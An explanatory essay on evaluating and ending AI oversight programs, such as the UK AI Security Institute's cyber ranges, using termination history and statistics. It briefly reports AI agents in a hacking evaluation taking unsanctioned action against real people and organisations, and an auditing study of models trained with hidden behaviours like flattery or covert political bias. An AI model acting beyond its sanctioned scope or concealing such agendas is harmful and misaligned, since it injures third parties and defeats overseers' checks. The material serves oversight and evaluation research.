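# Ending AI oversight programs and evaluations that do not work

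## Oversight programs, the ways they fail and the ways they end

An oversight program is an organised effort, public or private, to detect or reduce harm from a technology. Examples include food inspectorates, car crash tests and mandatory warnings on packets. Governments and companies have recently been building such programs for artificial intelligence, and some of them will not work. How to end a public program is an old question, but early scholars wrote little about it. In *A theory of termination in the policy process*, DeLeon (1977) attributed this neglect to the fact that people find ending programs unpleasant to contemplate and politically hard to do, which left scholars few cases to study.

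For AI, the programs take three main forms: safety institutes, evaluations and mitigation mandates.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to block a release. The United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 leading systems, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body.

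An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. AISI's many evaluations include "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into step by step without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest range so far. With their safeguards against misuse switched off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

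A mitigation mandate is a legal duty to take a specified step meant to reduce harm from AI, such as an audit, a label or a human review. A recent example is in the European Union's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required companies to make clear to users that a chatbot is an AI and to label images or text that AI has produced (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Made by AI?*, 2026). Exceptions include AI-written text on matters of public interest, which needs no label if a person has substantively reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection part of the duty, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley.

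### Agencies, programs, duties and functions

An agency, a program, a legal duty and a function can each end while the others continue, though people often speak of "closing" any of them as if it were one act. An agency is an organisation with staff and a budget. A program, in the narrow sense, is an activity that an agency runs. A legal duty binds someone, often a private company, whether or not a particular agency exists. The function is the job that the other three serve, such as protecting customers from overcharging or finding out whether a model can break into a company's network.

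The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the oldest independent regulatory agency in the United States, was dismantled in this way. Congress created it in 1887 to protect businesses and farmers who shipped goods by rail from the railroads' monopoly power. The founding law was ten pages long and required that rates be "reasonable and just". Congress later added pipelines (1906), trucks and buses (1935), and inland and coastal shipping (1940). The ICC began to lose work in 1967, when nearly all of its safety oversight passed to the new Department of Transportation, but it kept economic regulation. This history comes from *Senate Report 104-176* (1995), which the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation wrote to explain its own bill to close the agency.

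Congress passed the law closing the ICC in December 1995, and the agency ceased to exist on 1 January 1996, but much of its work continued. A new agency, the Surface Transportation Board, took over the remaining railroad work and some other duties, and the Department of Transportation took over the remaining trucking work, according to the Board's *ICC Information*. Under *49 U.S.C. § 1302*, the Board performs every function the ICC had on its last day unless the closing law provides otherwise.

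The *ICC Termination Act of 1995* shows how many details such a handover has to settle. It transferred staff, property and records along with the functions they belonged to, as well as leftover money, which could be used for severance. The ICC's existing orders and licences stayed in force until someone with authority changed them, but the Board had to promptly rescind any regulation based on a repealed law. Pending cases continued if the underlying function had survived and otherwise, with a few exceptions, ended. Congress also told the Secretary of Transportation to keep enforcing the ICC's rules on which truckers could insure themselves.

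A small example shows the difference between the four terms. The ICC ran an informal program for settling claims over household goods damaged in a move, and the program ended when the agency did. It was replaced by a law that requires moving companies to offer their customers arbitration as a condition of their licence. The function, giving customers a way to pursue complaints about damaged goods, continued without the agency or the program.

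The same separation applies to AI. If AISI closed, another government or the companies might go on testing models for hacking ability. If AISI dropped one cyber range, the institute would remain. An institute could also keep its building, name and budget while nobody there did the testing that justified them. A decision to end something therefore has to begin by specifying whether it means the institute, one of its evaluations, or the testing as a whole.

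### Five kinds of failure

"It doesn't work" covers at least five different conditions, and they call for different responses.

The first way a program can fail is by having a wrong theory. Every program rests on the assumption that its work will reduce a particular harm, and if that assumption is false, doing the work well achieves nothing. The ICC's trucking regulation is a plausible case. The ICC's original theory was that shippers needed protection from railroad monopolies. Congress extended its authority to trucks and buses after the railroads complained of unfair competition, which is close to the opposite problem. Congress began easing entry into trucking in 1980, and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation counted 25,000 new carriers between 1982 and 1990. That growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that trucking customers had needed a commission to protect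 them from monopoly. A better-run ICC would have kept more truckers out. The remedy for a wrong theory is to end the program, or at least the part that rests on the mistake.

A program can also fail because a sound idea is carried out badly. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This was a serious fault for a testing body, but it lay in how the institute contained its tests and gives no reason to think that testing models for hacking ability is pointless. AISI published an account of the incident, changed the security of its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained. The natural response to this kind of failure is to repair the program, as long as someone can specify the repair and check that it worked.

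A program becomes obsolete when it worked but conditions have since changed. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a series of harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security body. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. By 1 December, two models had solved that as well. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reported that the institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". Nobody had made a mistake in the ordinary sense, and the result was informative because it showed a large jump in ability over eight months. The range still separated the two new models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't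 separate two models that both solve it every time. Its function is as important as before, so the remedy is to replace the range.

Net harm through false assurance is the most unpleasant of the five failures, because the program leads others to relax their precautions and leaves people less safe than they would be without it. Standard evaluations cap how much computing an AI agent may use on a task, and AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. A company that sees a reassuring score from a capped test might release a model with light safeguards, and an attacker willing to pay for a longer run would then get a more capable tool than the test had indicated.

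Some invented numbers show how a test with real detecting power can still do damage. Imagine 100 dangerous models. With no test, the companies' own caution stops 50 of them. Now add a test that catches 40 of the 100. The companies relax about the 60 that passed, and their own caution now stops only a tenth of those, which is 6. The total has fallen from 50 to 46. The test finds dangerous models and the world is worse off for having it. Here the urgent step is to stop issuing the assurance, even before anyone decides whether to repair the test or end it. (Tests can err in the other direction too. AISI noted earlier in 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so success on a range may overstate what a model could do to a well-guarded network.)

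Nobody has shown that the remaining programs have an effect. Evidence can be missing because a program is too new, because nobody has studied it, or because the studies were too weak to detect an effect. The EU's labelling duty is four months old, so nobody could yet have good evidence that it reduces deception, and it would be unreasonable to count that against it.

The second of these is easy to underrate. Suppose labels cut the share of readers fooled by a fake picture from 30% to 25%, which would be a worthwhile gain across a continent. A researcher shows the picture with a label to 100 people and without one to another 100. The standard error of the difference, roughly how far chance alone will typically push the result, is about 6 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point effect. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the trial would miss the effect about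 seven times in eight, so "no significant effect" is the expected result even though the label works. With 2,000 people in each group, the standard error drops to about 1.4 points, and the trial would detect the effect about 94% of the time. If that larger trial found no significant effect, this would be strong evidence against the label, and evaluators would need to ask whether the theory was wrong or the execution poor.

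If a program has not been shown to work, the remedy is a study good enough to change someone's mind. The program should not run indefinitely without one, and a program that could have arranged such a study for ten years and never did deserves less patience than a new one.

It is seldom obvious why a program failed, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the diagnosis. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, gives the example of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a US government lender. After congressional investigations in 1950 and 1951, both parties accepted that outsiders had influenced who got loans. Democrats treated this mainly as bad execution and wanted a single administrator and a rule that every loan serve the public interest. Republicans wanted the lender abolished. Lewis concludes that judgements of success and failure depend on political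 predispositions. This seems accurate as a description, and it is a reason to write down what would count as each kind of failure before a scandal breaks.

### Termination, restructuring and slow loss

From here on, termination means the complete ending of a program, agency, test or duty, with no successor. Restructuring means a merger, split, transfer or change of remit after which some of the work continues. Despite its title, the ICC Termination Act was mostly a restructuring by these definitions, though Congress did terminate some functions.

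In 1994 Republicans promised to close three science agencies in the US Interior Department, with a different outcome for each. After winning Congress, they eliminated the Bureau of Mines, its staff and most of its functions, which is about as close to complete termination as a working agency gets. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff and functions moved into the United States Geological Survey. The Geological Survey, the third agency, continued as it had since 1879. Lewis still counts the Biological Service as terminated because he includes agencies whose name, location and function all changed, even if staff and some of the work remained. He excludes agencies that only changed their names or moved whole into a larger body.

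Researchers disagree about what counts as the end of a public organisation. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, trace the disagreement to two ways of looking at the state. Scholars interested in political control see every structural change as a decision by politicians and tend to count most changes as endings, and some count even a new name. When the Dutch government renamed its air traffic security body "Air Traffic Control Netherlands" in 1998, the organisation continued, but the name marked a turn from a domestic task to a shared European one. Scholars interested in institutions see the same events as adaptation by a body trying to survive, and count an ending only when the organisation has ceased to exist in any form. Scholars also disagree about mergers. One approach treats a merger as the end of both organisations and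 the start of a new one, while another looks for a dominant partner that continues.

The choice of definition greatly affects the statistics. Broad definitions produce far more "deaths" than narrow ones, and Kuipers and colleagues warn that findings based on different definitions cannot be combined. The narrow definition is safer for someone deciding about an oversight program, because renaming alone changes neither the work nor its results, and a transfer may either save a useful function from a bad organisation or move a useless one to where it is harder to find.

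An agency can also fade without any formal decision to end it. Between 1980 and 1995 the ICC's annual appropriation fell from $80 million to about $30 million and its staff from nearly 2,000 to around 300, and in 1985 Congress cut the number of commissioners from eleven to five. Congress was also deregulating one industry after another, so the staff cuts partly matched a drop in the ICC's work. It is more worrying when an agency keeps all its duties but loses the means to perform them. The US counterpart to AISI has been renamed and has lost staff. It has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

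A program that slowly loses resources is hard to judge, because the loss itself causes poor execution. If an inspectorate loses four-fifths of its staff but keeps the same duties, within a few years there will be real evidence that it inspects badly. That evidence does not help settle whether inspection was a good idea in the first place.

### Two errors

Officials can err by keeping a program that fails or by ending one that works. In an example of the first error, the ICC stayed open for eighteen years after President Carter cited its ineffectiveness in 1977, although Congress stripped out much of its regulation in the meantime. The Eisenhower administration may have made the second error when it closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics after the bureau's cotton price forecasts angered members of Congress, since unwelcome forecasts can still be good.

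Neither case is a clear example. In 1995, Congress still thought some of the ICC's functions were worth preserving. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had other opponents. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation had consistently opposed it, and a community survey in Mississippi had offended Southern conservatives over race. Its closure was also a restructuring, since its functions went to two other agricultural agencies. Lewis cites it as an example of political opposition and does not judge the quality of its forecasts. The closure is therefore only a possible example of the second error.

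Keeping a failing program uses up money and skilled people's time, and if the program gives false assurance, it does harm every year it runs. Ending a working program lets the harm it was preventing return, and restarting it means hiring and training staff again because the original staff have gone elsewhere. Wrongly ending a program may also be harder to detect. Someone can still test a running program and discover that it should have ended, but once an oversight program has closed, the people who would have noticed the harm returning may have left.

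A government can make two errors with oversight programs, closing one that works or keeping one that doesn't. With the same evidence, reducing one error increases the other. A government that closes programs at the first sign of trouble will rarely fund a useless one for long, but it will close some good ones after a bad year. Requiring proof of failure before closing a program protects more of the good ones but keeps useless ones running longer. Only better evidence reduces both errors at once, and it is unusually hard to get for programs meant to prevent rare disasters.

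## Telling whether an oversight program works when disasters are rare

The most direct evidence about an oversight program is whether the disaster it is meant to prevent has happened. For rare disasters, this evidence accumulates very slowly. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening in any year without a program to prevent it, a government sets up such a program, and ten years pass without the disaster. There was a 60% chance of that happening even without the program (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), so the ten years are very little evidence that the program did anything.

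### How long a quiet record has to be

Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis at the 95% level if it gives the observed data, or anything more extreme, a chance below 5%. If the annual risk of a disaster is 5%, the chance of n years without one is roughly e^(−0.05n). This falls to about 5% when 0.05n reaches 3, so it would take about 60 years without a disaster to reject a 5% annual risk.

Doctors use the same arithmetic for operations that have not yet gone wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advise surgeons that after n patients without a given complication, its risk could still be as high as 3/n, for n above 30. For smaller n, the exact formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). By this formula, after three years without a disaster, about as long as the UK's AI Security Institute has existed, the annual risk could still be as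 high as 63%.

Collecting more exposure per year helps, but often not enough. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States, which is 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. They add that measuring safety gets harder as the cars get safer, because there are fewer deaths to count. A government watching for a national disaster is worse off than a carmaker because it has only one country to observe and can't collect data faster the way a carmaker can by adding cars.

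Even 60 years without a disaster would show only that the annual risk was below 5%, not that the program had lowered it. A good program would also usually fail this test. If it halved the annual risk to 2.5%, there would still be about a 78% chance of at least one disaster in 60 years.

To detect a halved rate properly, evaluators have to count disasters instead of waiting for none. Even if everyone agreed that the old rate was exactly 5% a year, evaluators would need about 390 years to have an 80% chance of noticing that the program had cut it to 2.5%. In that time they would expect around 19 disasters without the program and 10 with it. Over a shorter period, the likely counts would overlap too much to tell the two cases apart that reliably. Evaluators would need longer still if they also had to estimate the old rate from a patchy record.

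Wars between states are a real example of this problem. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, counted those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years, about half the earlier rate. Yet when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, 62% contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The post-war pattern would have to continue for roughly another hundred years before we could distinguish it from chance.

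Other researchers disagree. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that used different methods or a broader sample of wars and placed a possible change around 1950 or 1965. Clauset accepts that a real change may have happened, but not a dramatic one. Specialists with 180 years of data cannot agree whether the rate of wars has halved, so supporters and critics of a safety institute will not be able to use five years of data to settle whether the rate of disasters has.

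A count of zero also depends on how hard anyone looked. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the second question. If nobody would have noticed a dangerous model helping an attacker, the absence of reported attacks is weaker evidence than even the 60-year calculation implies.

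### Evidence that arrives sooner

Evaluators can get evidence sooner by examining the steps that lead to a disaster. In a seeded test, someone plants known faults and measures what share of them the oversight program finds. In 2015, undercover staff from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners employed by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). ABC News reported that the screeners missed them in 67 of 70 attempts. Seventy trials are enough to put the true detection rate for attempts of that kind between 1% and 12%. Fortune (2017) reported that a repeat two years later found a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%. A record without disasters could not have revealed this, because even a checkpoint that misses nearly every weapon can have such a record if hardly anyone brings one.

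Seeded tests mislead when the people being tested know about them. TSA had two groups run the same test scenarios, one from headquarters and one from the local airport. *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the local teams consistently recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints. The auditors saw how screeners could recognise the local tests. At one airport the official in charge of the tests was standing at the checkpoint, and at another a screener told them that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. TSA was sending the local teams' higher figures to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

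The planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 AI models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58% with the best additional tool. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Across all the tools, it averaged 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The researchers suspect that faults which arise by accident in training may be more diffuse, and so harder to find than any of these. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better, so the figures apply to this auditor and these faults, not to AI auditing in general.

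A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. *AuditBench* let the auditor submit ten guesses and counted a success if any was right, so nine wrong guesses did not lower its score. A regulator's wrong guesses would have consequences. Suppose an institute tests 1,000 models, of which ten are dangerous, with a test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test will flag about 58 models, of which only eight are dangerous. Companies that received the 50 false alarms might reasonably start to ignore the institute.

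Counting false alarms has problems, however. An institute can reduce the count to zero by never raising an alarm. Some apparent false alarms are also correct. The models in *AuditBench* had quirks before anyone planted a behaviour in them, so a guess that missed the planted behaviour could still describe a real fault. And if a company fixes a model after a warning and nothing bad happens, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the warning was correct.

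Evaluators can also track what happens to a program's findings after it reports them. From 2015 onwards, TSA's headquarters inspectors submitted nine security weaknesses to a new agency-wide repair process. GAO found that by September 2018 the process had not formally resolved any of them, and that in some cases TSA had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. GAO considered the inspectors' tests good, but the benefit to passengers was still doubtful, and the program's detection rate would not have shown this. Tracking findings matters a great deal for AI safety institutes, most of which cannot block a release and so depend on someone else to act.

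The share of findings that companies act on can overstate or understate a program's effect. An institute could raise it by reporting only small faults that companies are happy to fix. A company could close a finding on paper and leave the fault in place, or fix the fault without telling the institute. Evaluators can guard against some of this by testing for the same fault again after the claimed repair.

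The remaining option is to compare places or periods with and without the program. This is hard when disasters are rare, but comparing more common harms, such as fraud complaints, can work. The choice of baseline often causes errors. Clauset counted ten large wars between 1914 and 1939, one every 2.7 years. The rate fell by nearly four-fifths after 1940 if the comparison starts in 1914, but only by half if it starts in 1823. Governments tend to create oversight programs after a run of disasters, so the period just before a program is often unusually bad, and some improvement would have followed without it.

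Comparing countries with and without an oversight program can mislead, because a country that adopts one may have had more trouble to begin with. A new program can also raise the number of recorded incidents simply by looking for them. With AI, a company that fixes a model because one government's testers found a fault will often release the fixed model everywhere, so countries without a testing program benefit too and the comparison understates what the program achieved.

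### Deciding when the tests have gone on long enough

Seeded tests produce a series of hits and misses, and someone has to decide when to stop testing. Officials who can keep testing until they like the result will usually get one they like. A stopping rule fixed before anyone knows the results prevents this. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the standard rule during the Second World War, and it is designed to reach a decision after as few tests as possible.

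Suppose an institute claims to find 80% of planted faults, and a ministry regards 50% as unacceptable. The ministry will accept a 5% chance of ending an institute that really finds 80%, and a 5% chance of clearing one that really finds 50%. After each test, it calculates how much more probable the result was at 80% than at 50%. A hit is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable, and a miss is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as probable. Multiplying these ratios gives the weight of all the evidence so far. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) sets out for hit-or-miss trials. Each hit adds ln 1.6 = 0.470 to a running total, and each miss adds ln 0.4 = −0.916.

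The two limits depend on α, the chance of wrongly clearing the institute, and β, the chance of wrongly ending it. The lecture notes *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* give the upper limit as (1 − β)/α and the lower as β/(1 − α). If both error rates are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19, or +2.944 and −2.944 in natural logarithms. Testing continues while the total lies between them.

| Tests so far | Total if every test is a miss | Total if every test is a hit |
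|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.92 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −1.83 | 0.94 |
| 3 | −2.75 | 1.41 |
| 4 | −3.67 (ends the program) | 1.88 |
| 5 | | 2.35 |
| 6 | | 2.82 |
| 7 | | 3.29 (clears the program) |

Four straight misses end the program and seven straight hits clear it. Misses count for more because they are more surprising. An institute that finds 80% of faults would miss all four in about one set of four tests in 600. Most real runs mix hits and misses, and each miss cancels about two hits. An institute with three hits and five misses has a total of 3 × 0.470 − 5 × 0.916 = −3.17, so the ministry ends the program. The airport screeners who found three items in 70 would have failed this test within eight attempts, whatever the order of their hits.

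The formulas in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* give an average of about 14 tests if the institute really achieves 80%, and about 12 if it achieves 50%. A test with a fixed number of trials would need 28 to keep both errors below 5%. No other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average in these two cases, a result that Wald proved with Jacob Wolfowitz. (The limits themselves are slightly approximate, and *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a US Census Bureau paper, deals with the exact version.)

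The rule works badly when the institute's true detection rate is roughly midway between the two figures. At 65%, hits and misses nearly cancel out, so the test takes 20 or more trials on average and the verdict is close to a coin toss. This is tolerable if the ministry doesn't mind whether a 65% institute passes or fails, which it should decide before choosing the figures.

The calculation also assumes that each test is independent of the last, which isn't true in airports. Once screeners at one checkpoint notice testers, word reaches the other checkpoints, so TSA's headquarters inspectors test several at once and then leave. Four misses in one afternoon by the same tired evaluator are much weaker evidence than four independent misses. The same is true of four misses in an AI evaluation if the testers planted four versions of one fault.

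Clinical trials use a related method called a futility rule. Partway through a trial, statisticians calculate the chance of a positive result if the trial continues, assuming that the drug works as well as its makers hoped. If that chance is very low, they recommend stopping. Suppose the institute has five hits after 14 trials of its fixed 28-trial test, in which it needs 19 hits to pass. It would then need a hit in every one of the remaining 14 trials. Even at a true hit rate of 80%, the chance of that is 0.8^14, or about 4%, so there is little point in continuing.

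Wald's test is used to choose between two claims about the program. A futility stop is only a prediction that the current trial won't succeed, and the reason might be a weak drug, too few patients or a poor design. Trial sponsors can often overrule a futility recommendation. A futility rule is therefore a good way to decide when to stop a study of an oversight program, but not whether to end the program itself, unless the study was strong enough that a working program would very probably have passed.

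### How a politician learns from failures

Governments seldom run seeded tests before closing an agency and instead wait for something to go wrong. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) presents a mathematical model of a politician who learns this way. Carpenter and Lewis observe that agencies rarely make the news, and that the news is usually bad when they do, so a politician receives occasional bad news with long gaps in between.

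In the model, an agency can disappoint the politician who created it by defecting, which means doing something the politician did not want, or by failing at something both of them wanted. Defections occur at rate δ and failures at rate φ. Both follow a Poisson process, the standard description of rare events that occur independently at a constant average rate. Each event causes the politician a loss of random size, usually small and occasionally large. The politician knows the rate λ at which the average agency accumulates losses, but does not know δ or φ for this agency and has to learn them from its record.

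The politician does this by keeping a tally of the agency's losses minus what an average agency would have cost over the same time. In quiet periods the tally falls steadily at rate λ. When the agency fails or defects, it jumps. Carpenter and Lewis prove that the best policy is to close the agency the first time the tally passes a fixed barrier η:

η = α / [π(λπ − α)] + C_term

Here α is δ + φ, the combined rate of bad events, and C_term is the cost of closing the agency. The symbol π is the sum of the two parameters that govern the size of individual losses, not the number 3.14, and a larger π means that losses tend to be smaller. The formula requires α to be less than λπ, so the first term is positive and the barrier always lies above C_term.

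As an invented example, suppose λ = 1 unit of loss a year, α = 1, π = 2 and C_term = 1. The first term is 1/[2 × (2 − 1)] = 0.5, so the barrier is 1.5. If an agency has one quiet year and then a failure costing 3 units, its tally is −1 + 3 = 2, so the politician closes it. If the same failure comes after two quiet years, the tally is 1, so the agency stays open.

The extra 0.5 is the value of waiting. Closing the agency is practically irreversible, while keeping it for another year leaves both choices open, and that year may show that the agency was unlucky rather than incompetent. At a tally of 1, the agency's excess losses only match the cost of closing it. Closure is justified only when the evidence is bad enough to outweigh the value of waiting as well.

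Between bad events the tally can only fall, so it can cross the barrier only when one occurs. In the model, politicians therefore always close agencies after a visible failure. New agencies are fairly safe because they have had little time to accumulate a bad record, and old ones are fairly safe because the worst have already been closed. The risk of closure should therefore start at zero, rise to a peak and then decline. Carpenter and Lewis found roughly this pattern among US federal agencies.

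The model has serious gaps as a guide to what a government should do. The barrier depends on α, which the politician is still trying to learn, so nobody could calculate the barrier precisely in practice. The model also leaves out restructuring and assumes the agency cannot learn from its mistakes. The largest problem for an oversight program is that the tally includes only losses. A useless program in a calm field gains credit every quiet year, while a good program in a dangerous field is blamed for disasters even though they would have been more frequent without it. A politician who follows the policy perfectly can therefore keep the useless program and end the good one.

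### The break-even chance

To avoid this, a decision has to include the harm that the program prevents. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence so far, that the program works. If it works, it averts harm worth B each year. It costs C each year either way. If it doesn't work, it causes harm H through false assurance. (If a working program also leads people to relax their precautions, B should be the benefit after subtracting that.) The program is worth keeping when its expected benefit exceeds its expected costs:

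pB − (1 − p)H − C > 0

Solving for p gives the break-even chance:

p = (C + H) / (B + H)

Suppose an institute costs $50 million a year and, if it works, halves a 5% annual chance of a disaster costing $80 billion. The expected benefit of a working institute, B, is then 2.5% of $80 billion, or $2 billion a year. If a useless institute does no harm beyond its budget, the break-even chance that the institute works is 50/2,000, or 2.5%. On these figures, a government should keep an institute even if it thinks the institute will probably fail. If a useless institute also creates false assurance that costs $200 million a year, the break-even chance rises to 250/2,200, or about 11%. If false assurance costs $1 billion a year, it rises to 35%. The budget affects the break-even chance far less than false assurance does, although public arguments about closing programs are usually about the budget.

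The same arithmetic shows how many seeded tests a decision needs. Start from an even chance that the institute works, in the sense of finding 80% of planted faults and not 50%. Each miss multiplies the odds by 0.4. After two misses p is 14%, after three it is 6%, and after four it is 2.5%. With no false assurance, Wald's limit of four misses happens to fall almost exactly at break-even. With H at $200 million the government should already have stopped after three. The 5% error rates in Wald's test are only a convention, and a government that knows its costs can do better by choosing the limits to suit them. (An institute that finds half of all faults is seldom worthless, of course, and a fuller calculation would give it part of B.)

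All of this depends on B, the easiest number to inflate. If the institute would avert $200 million a year instead of $2 billion, the break-even chance with no false assurance rises from 2.5% to 25%. Supporters can justify almost any program by imagining a large enough disaster. Caution can have the same effect by accident. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2022 copy of a statistics paper, warns that 95% upper limits may backfire when used to make decisions.

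Replacing 5% in the calculation with 63%, the upper limit after three quiet years, for instance, would raise B to about $25 billion and lower the break-even chance to 0.2%, which almost any program would pass. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being candid instead of conservative, which here means using the best estimate of the risk and its full range of uncertainty.

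Waiting can be worthwhile here too. If p is slightly below break-even and another ten seeded tests would take a month, closing the institute today saves about $4 million but gives up the chance to find out that it works. The case for waiting is much weaker when nobody has planned tests or when false assurance is causing harm in the meantime.

So far the calculation has compared the program with doing nothing. If the government could spend the same money on something better, the program has to beat that too. Let V be the net benefit of the best alternative, after its costs. The break-even chance becomes:

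p = (C + H + V) / (B + H)

Suppose the $50 million could pay for computer security work worth $300 million a year, so that V is $250 million. The break-even chance then rises from 2.5% to 15% with no false assurance, and from 11% to 23% with H at $200 million. If an institute does no harm when it fails, a 10% chance of working would be enough to keep it when the money has no other use, but not when the money could fund the security work. The case for closing it therefore depends on the money actually going to that work. If a closed program's budget returns to the treasury, V depends on how the treasury uses it and may be close to zero.

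## Why programs without evidence of effect continue

Governments often keep programs that nobody has shown to work, sometimes even after evidence suggests that they don't. DeLeon gave six reasons in a 1977 essay on termination. People dislike thinking about endings or admitting a mistake. Officials design institutions to last. Organisations adapt when threatened, for instance by taking up a new goal after meeting or failing at the old one ("dynamic conservatism"). Staff form coalitions with the people the program serves. Laws protect employees and beneficiaries from abrupt change. Finally, anyone who wants to close a program must spend money and political effort before the closure brings any benefit.

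Twenty years later, after congressional Republicans had drawn up a plan to eliminate selected programs, deLeon (1997) concluded in *Afterward* that termination was still not easy, especially when unlikely allies joined forces out of self-interest. The list of six obstacles isn't ranked by importance, and research hasn't settled which ones matter most. *An Exploration of Policy and Program Termination*, a conference panel of the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), notes that few studies have investigated how terminations come about.

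### How a policy creates its own supporters

The usual explanation for a program's persistence is that its beneficiaries are few and organised, while the people who pay for it are many and scattered. A subsidy worth $100,000 to each of a thousand farms might cost each household a dollar. The farms will hire a lobbyist to defend it, but no household will fight it to save a dollar. US farm support, which began as help for impoverished farmers, continued long after the recipients had become far wealthier than the taxpayers supporting them.

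Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, point out a gap in this explanation. If the farms are organised well enough to defend a subsidy, they should also be able to obtain one that doesn't exist yet. Lobbying would then explain why the subsidy exists, but not why introducing it in the past makes it more likely to exist now. They argue that introducing a policy changes people's incentives, because people invest in order to benefit from it and are then willing to pay more to keep it.

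In the model, a firm operates in one of two sectors, A or B, for two periods, and pays a cost s each time it moves. Without the policy, the firm earns more in A. A policy such as a subsidy raises profits in B enough to make moving there worthwhile. It costs citizens C, which is more than it adds to the firm's profits in B. In the second period, the firm can offer a politician a contribution for enacting the policy. The politician cares about personal income and society's total wealth, and would sacrifice γ units of society's wealth for one more unit of income. Citizens make no counter-offer because each loses too little to organise.

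Let π_A be the firm's profit in A and π_B its profit in B with the policy. A firm that starts the second period in A would pay up to π_B − s − π_A for the policy, because it still has to pay s to move to B. A firm that starts in B would pay up to π_B + s − π_A, which is 2s more, because it has already paid to move in and would have to pay s to move out.

The politician's price also depends on where the firm is. The policy's net cost to society, before any moving costs, is Δ = C − (π_B − π_A). The politician needs at least (Δ + s)/γ if the firm is in A, but only (Δ − s)/γ if it is in B, because refusing the policy would then force the firm into a wasteful move. In an invented example, π_A = 10, π_B = 14, s = 2, C = 10 and γ = 1, so Δ = 6.

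| | Firm starts in A | Firm starts in B |
|---|---|---|
| Most the firm will pay | 2 | 6 |
| Least the politician will accept | 8 | 4 |
| Is there a deal? | No | Yes |

Suppose also that profits in B without the policy are 7. Then the firm will choose B in the first period only if the policy is already in force. The policy therefore exists in the second period if and only if it existed in the first, although nobody's tastes have changed.

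This can deter governments from good temporary measures. If the policy in the example also gave citizens a benefit of 15 in the first period only, running it for one period would leave them 5 better off. But it would run for two periods and cost them 20, leaving them 5 worse off. Citizens who foresee this will prefer that the policy never start.

The result disappears if there are no moving costs. It also disappears if the politician cares only about society's wealth, in which case the policy never passes, or only about income, in which case it always does. Voters who saw a bad policy introduced might elect someone harder to buy, but the model rules this out. It makes the testable prediction that policies should last longer where beneficiaries have sunk more money into them. The consultants who learned to carry out an oversight program's audits have made such an investment, as have companies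 that opposed a rule but have since paid to comply with it.

Close referendums offer a rough check on whether enactment itself makes a policy last, because measures that barely pass and measures that barely fail should otherwise be much alike. In US states since 1900, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place a hundred years later, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. So enacting a policy does make it more likely to last. However, there was no sign that the policies had built up support over time. The best-fitting explanation was that people stopped thinking about the issue after the vote. Coate and Morris's mechanism may still matter where investments are large, but inattention seems to explain much of the persistence.

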